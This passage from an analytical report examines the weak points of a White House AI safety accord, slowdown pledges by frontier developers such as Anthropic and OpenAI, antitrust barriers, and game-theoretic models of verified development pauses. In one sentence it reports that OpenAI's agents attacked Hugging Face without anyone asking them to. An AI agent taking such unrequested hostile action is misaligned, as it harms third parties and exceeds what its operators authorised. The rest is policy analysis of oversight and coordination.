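Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

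The Pentagon accepted the limits in the contract, then threatened a penalty on other business to get them removed. This differs from a tolerated breach or withheld performance, and is closer to Fearon's example of governments that threaten tariffs to reopen trade terms already in force. It also shows that a government does not always use its leverage to get more safety from a company.

### How such agreements could fail

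The three cases suggest one way a safety agreement could fail without anyone openly breaking it, though only some of the steps have happened.

| Step | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duties | The accord has no testing standards, and the board review is only an aim | Companies choose the easiest reading |
| Auditors chosen and paid by the company | The accord allows it | Auditors narrow or soften their findings |
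| Staff who cannot stop a launch | The accord gives them no such power | A company releases a model despite their objections |
| A government that depends on the supplier | Agencies sought Anthropic's new model while the Pentagon called the company a risk | Officials overlook a safety failure to keep access |
| Tolerance exchanged for favours | The same officials deal with the companies on several matters | They excuse a failure in return for something else |

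An auditor's incentives depend partly on whether anyone else will see its work. Suppose an audit contract is worth 10 to the auditor over its expected life, and reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. The expected loss from reporting is then 3. If the auditor keeps quiet and the fault later becomes public, it loses 20 through damage to its reputation. Reporting is therefore better for the auditor only if the chance of exposure is above 15 per cent. Publishing the reports would raise that chance, and having someone other than the company choose the auditor would reduce the expected loss from reporting.

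Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, so payment alone doesn't necessarily make an audit unreliable. But the law sets financial auditors' duties and a regulator inspects their work, while the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods.

The internal team must ensure that the company fixes any faults, but the accord does not authorise it to delay a release until that happens. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. According to KSL, three OpenAI researchers said in October that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. This is only their account. OpenAI had also delayed a new model over safety concerns in the week of the accord, so managers do sometimes delay a launch, but this does not show whether safety staff can get a delay when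 managers don't want one.

The evidence on dependence is stronger. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A government that needs a model this much would lose a good deal by cutting off the supplier over a missed audit. But the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic even though it relied on Claude, and it reduced the disruption to itself by allowing six months to replace Claude. Dependence may therefore delay a penalty without preventing it.

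For the last step, one possible favour is relief from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The accord requires the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause might give them the protection they need to discuss safety, including the slowdown that Amodei called for in September. If it did, officials could threaten to withdraw the protection from a company that missed its deadlines, or they could leave it in place and ignore the missed deadlines in return for help elsewhere. But Ferguson has said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions, so the companies cannot count on this favour. An exchange would be easier to identify if, for example, the task force excused a company's missed January deadline just after the company had accepted new terms for military use.

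## Case reports and a model: slowdown pledges between rival AI developers

The companies that signed the White House accord promised the government better safety controls but did not promise one another to slow down. Even so, several of their leaders have said publicly that AI is advancing too fast. Between June and November 2026 they made offers, endorsements and schedule changes that pointed towards a pacing agreement, though none seems to exist.

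### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. The essay reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own systems. If the trend continued, a model might one day design and train its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

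According to TokenFeed's *claude is now helping build the next claude*, Anthropic said it would slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other leading developers agreed to do the same in a verifiable way. This conditional pledge came about three months after the company had dropped its general pledge to pause. Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, rules on what would start and end it, and someone to oversee it. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic also expected a pause to be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo (Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)).

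Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building AI had made progress much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, and added that pacing did not mean halting training.

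His plan had three steps. The last column of the table gives the position in early December.

| Step | What it requires | Who has to act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | No published agreement on limits |
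| Global coordination | Talks with authoritarian governments, with attention to verification | Governments | Steps towards a US–China hotline for incidents |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

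Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

These were parallel statements. No published text seems to commit one frontier developer to another on the pace of development, so there is no obligated or entitled party. If Google started a larger training run, it would not be breaking a promise to Anthropic. Two companies made much the same promise about embedded evaluators, but each made it separately and could withdraw it without the other's consent.

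### The antitrust obstacle

The companies have a legal reason to keep their statements separate. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A company may still decide on its own to slow down, even if it knows a rival is doing the same. But a dependable slowdown needs assurances, such as a promise to delay a training run until March if the other side also waits. A court would look for an exchange of such assurances as evidence of an illegal agreement.

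Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that companies should work together on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation. Shared testing standards are probably safer legally than a shared limit on training, because they need not reduce what any company produces, but they would also do less to slow development.

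A federal antitrust waiver would help, but the head of the Federal Trade Commission has said he is suspicious of AI companies that seek one. A waiver would also protect them only in part, since state governments and customers can bring antitrust cases too. Congress could give firmer protection by writing an exemption into law. It could also make the slowdown compulsory, so that companies would not need an agreement with their rivals.

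### What the developers did after September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). General support for pacing had little visible effect on the companies' products that autumn, but none of these releases broke a promise, because Amodei had not proposed to stop releasing models and Hassabis had promised nothing specific.

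Anthropic's research was also speeding up. On 5 November METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and thought about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from the company's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure properly. Much of the work behind it came before the September essay, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

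On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research was exempt. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had postponed some launches while it improved its detection of misuse, and had delayed full internal use of one advanced model for further testing.

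Amodei said the company needed the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

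A six-week delay is small next to METR's estimate. A company working at double speed makes 104 weeks of progress in a year, measured at its old pace. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 92, or 77 per cent more than the 52 it used to make. Anthropic continued research on a smaller scale rather than stopping completely. The delay may still have set Anthropic back considerably relative to its rivals over the same six weeks, which is the comparison Amodei had in mind.

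Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the dates, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Before the announcement, Anthropic had already told investors, in its October filing for its sale of shares, that it was delaying a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but suspects that it presented the delay as leadership once the shares had been listed on 19 November.

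The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides for itself whether an experiment is safety research or capability research. Embedded evaluators could check both the schedule and the rule. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Zvi, a blogger who follows the company closely, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them full employee access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

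OpenAI's partial pause in August came before Amodei's essay and resulted from its own safety framework, not any understanding with a rival. On 30 November, the company published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Neither Google nor xAI seems to have announced a delay like Anthropic's.

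### Why a conditional pledge may never take effect

Alder and Birch are two invented AI developers. Each can slow down or race. The table lists Alder's payoff first and Birch's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers prefer slowing together to racing together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Without an agreement, they both race and get a payoff of 2.

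Suppose Alder pledges to slow down only if Birch verifiably does too. If Birch refuses, Alder races and gets a payoff of 2, as it would have without the pledge. If Birch accepts, Alder gets 3. Alder loses nothing by pledging if Birch refuses, so an observer learns little from the pledge about how much Alder would sacrifice for safety. Birch should accept, because its best outcome of 4 requires Alder to slow down alone, which Alder has ruled out.

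Even if Alder and Birch both make the pledge, they may keep racing. If each promises to slow down when the other does, both can race forever without breaking their promise, so they need a common starting date. Anthropic's June offer partly avoids this problem because its condition was that other developers agree to slow down, so a signed agreement would be enough to start the pause. But such an agreement again raises the issue of antitrust law.

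Doubts about verification can also keep the pledge from taking effect. If Birch slows with probability q, Alder expects 3q from slowing and at least 2 from racing, so it should refuse unless q is above two thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose Alder has four rivals, each 90 per cent likely to comply, and a single cheat reduces Alder's payoff from slowing to 0. The chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just below the threshold. With three rivals it would be about 73 per cent, which is above it.

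Some developers may also prefer the race. If Birch is behind, a joint slowdown could lock it into second place and give it a payoff of only 1.5, compared with 2 from racing. Birch will then never agree, and Alder will never have to slow down. Tech Trenches made this objection to the June pledge, saying it "never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. The objection is strong when the condition covers every serious competitor. A pledge to slow down if two or three named companies did so would be easier to trigger, though the companies left out could gain ground.

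The first step of Amodei's plan went better because it was unconditional and required fairly little sacrifice. A company that lets in evaluators loses some secrecy and staff time, but it does not give a rival several months' lead. Anthropic could therefore go first, and OpenAI followed within days.

### Restraint as a bargaining chip

A company can also use its own slowdown as a bargaining chip. Alder could slow down for one period and offer to continue only if Birch joins. Alder would get 0 instead of 2 in that period, but if Birch joined, Alder would get 3 instead of 2 in each period of the joint slowdown. If the joint slowdown would last ten periods, Alder would gain 10 in total, so it should make the offer if the chance that Birch joins is above 20 per cent. If it would last three periods, the chance has to be above 67 per cent.

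Birch gets 4 while Alder waits, so it has a reason to keep talking without answering. Alder therefore needs to set an end date and be ready to resume. It also needs to show Birch that the restraint is real, since a delay that nobody can verify gives Alder little leverage.

Anthropic has made no public offer of this kind. Its delay ends when it is satisfied with its own safety work, whatever its rivals do, and Amodei said he hoped the measures would be useful to others. The closest thing to a demand is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a law based on five principles, including limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A company that already restrains itself loses less from such a law than its rivals do, so it has a commercial interest in the law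 as well as a safety argument for it.

Critics have focused on that interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the rules would let established developers shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just held an $81 billion share offering can afford testing and delays more easily than a smaller challenger. The proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which eases this problem for small companies but not for a company trying to catch up.

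### A pause with a time limit

Even a signed and verified pause may become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, and asks how long each could deter the other from secretly continuing development.

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. Catching up therefore takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the time needed is

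T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ (delta) is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. If δ is about 13 per cent a month and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months. Gan also uses 12 months as the starting point for the full model.

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each can secretly break the agreement. Gan gives both countries the same illustrative payoffs.

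| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

These numbers combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the country's share of control over what follows, and the cost of development. When both countries pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a share worth 3, and subtracting a development cost of 0.2 gives 2.5. When both race, the chance falls to 60 per cent and the cost rises to 0.8, which gives 1.0.

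A country would cheat if nobody were watching, because 3.2 is more than 2.5. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing, at 1.0, is better than continuing to wait, at 0.6. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay as long as

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

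Detection depends on how much monitoring the countries do and how long they have. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme m times a month on average, and w months are available for a response, the chance of at least one discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach a 32 per cent chance, the countries need mw = 0.383, or m = 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring they need.

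Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It gains 1.5 from cooperating, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and will not pay more than that. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5,

or w ≥ 6.89 months. For other payoffs, Gan's condition is

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η,

where T here is the payoff from successful cheating, C from cooperation and R from a race, and η (eta) is the cost of a unit of monitoring. Both countries have to meet it.

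### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause. Research has diminishing returns to chips, so research capacity doubles only every twelve months. The gap in capability stays the same because neither side uses the new chips to build stronger models. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore has the same gap to close but more chips than it had on the first day.

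The next table shows what happens in the baseline example, where a country can restart as soon as it discovers cheating.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
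| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter cheating, but each would rather race than pay for it. An inspector who measured only the two sides' most capable models would see no change between month 18 and month 24.

The date when cooperation ends also depends heavily on other inputs. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if each side needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if each needs two. Doubling the growth rate of compute also ends it in month 10.9. If both countries must do the same amount of safety research and this is verified, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.

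The direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and different values would change the answer. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be overtaken but still be first to reach AI better than human experts in every field.

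At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence in this model, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. That minimum is enough only if governments calculate as the model assumes. Holding the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible, because a country that expects the other to race will race too.

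A pause may begin too early to hold. Gan also models a more dangerous scenario, in which a race at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let the follower overtake it than take that risk, so its threat to restart the race is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

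### From countries to companies

The gap between leading American developers is smaller than the gap between the two countries in Gan's model. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Cooperation requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, so no agreement could start. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement would become possible. Embedded evaluators might reduce the cost enough, since a company can admit them far more easily than a government can admit foreign inspectors. This would work only if the evaluators could see training schedules and chip use.

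If two developers are exactly level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so cooperation depends on how many months' lead would be decisive. Gan calculates that cooperation can never start if a six-month lead is decisive, but lasts until month 12.4 if the lead must be twelve months. A company that gets six months ahead may win many customers without putting its rivals out of business, so commercially, companies may have more time than countries. They might have much less time if the lead allowed one company's AI to improve itself rapidly.

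Companies may also gain less from a pause. A catastrophe would harm everyone, not only a company's investors and customers, and the company need not count all of that harm. It could also lose revenue to developers outside the agreement. If such losses reduced the payoff from a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.2 and left the other payoffs unchanged, the gain from cooperating would fall to 1.2, the temptation to cheat would rise, and the time needed for a response would go from 6.89 to 13.6 months. No agreement could then start, even with Gan's original follower.

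On the other hand, companies have a government above them, so a regulator could fine a cheat. In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is a return to the race, which also hurts the innocent side. With a fine worth 1.5, a caught cheat would get −0.5 instead of 1.0, the chance of detection would need to be only 19 per cent, and the minimum response time would drop to about 3.8 months. That is short enough for an agreement between the companies with equal compute, even if the cost of monitoring stays the same. A private agreement could carry such a fine only if the companies first gained the antitrust protection they lack.

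Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. To a Chinese developer that had not joined, a pause by all the American companies would look like one leader stopping alone. In Gan's example, a leader that does this stays ahead for only 12 months. A milder restriction, under which only the leader's researchers have to use older models, is roughly the effect of Amodei's proposed waiting period. It raises the simulated chance of a catastrophe worldwide from 80 to 87 per cent. The leader becomes safer, but the follower, which takes fewer precautions, catches up when its models are most dangerous. Gan did not test a wait of 60 to 90 days, so this result is a reason to examine the proposal, not an estimate of its effect.

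### Rules for ending and enforcing a pause

Some recent proposals specify when a pause would end. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan discusses, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. A known end date discourages late cheating, because a secret programme gains nothing if everyone restarts before it has caught up. But the five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's baseline example, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or some control over the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time in the model would stop falling.

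Deadlines for detecting and answering a breach should also become stricter over time. A rule that inspectors must discover cheating within a year would be just adequate on the first day of Gan's pause. If the follower began to cheat in month 12, it would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who discovered the cheating after ten months would meet the deadline but the follower would already have caught up. The usual three-month wait before suspending a treaty would also be too slow. Adding it to Gan's example would end cooperation at about month 7 instead of month 18.9, so a pacing agreement would need its own, faster rule for suspension.

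If companies have a right to restart quickly, a false alarm could lead them to resume training when no one has broken the agreement. Gan's model leaves out this disadvantage because it assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, but real inspectors would. In the Harvard games, brief punishments usually worked better than permanent ones. An agreement could apply the same idea by letting the other companies resume training for a fixed period while evaluators investigate, and requiring them to stop again if the accused company is cleared. The period would have to be short because the companies could not easily give up what they had learned during it.

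Amodei's proposals rely on the government for enforcement. A qualified agency could extend the 60-to-90-day wait, and regulators could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if they judged the risk unacceptable. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Amodei's proposals would let an agency stop a training run because its safeguards were inadequate, whereas the draft bill probably would not let it act until the danger was much closer. With catch-up times of a few months, the court case could also take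 up much of the time available.
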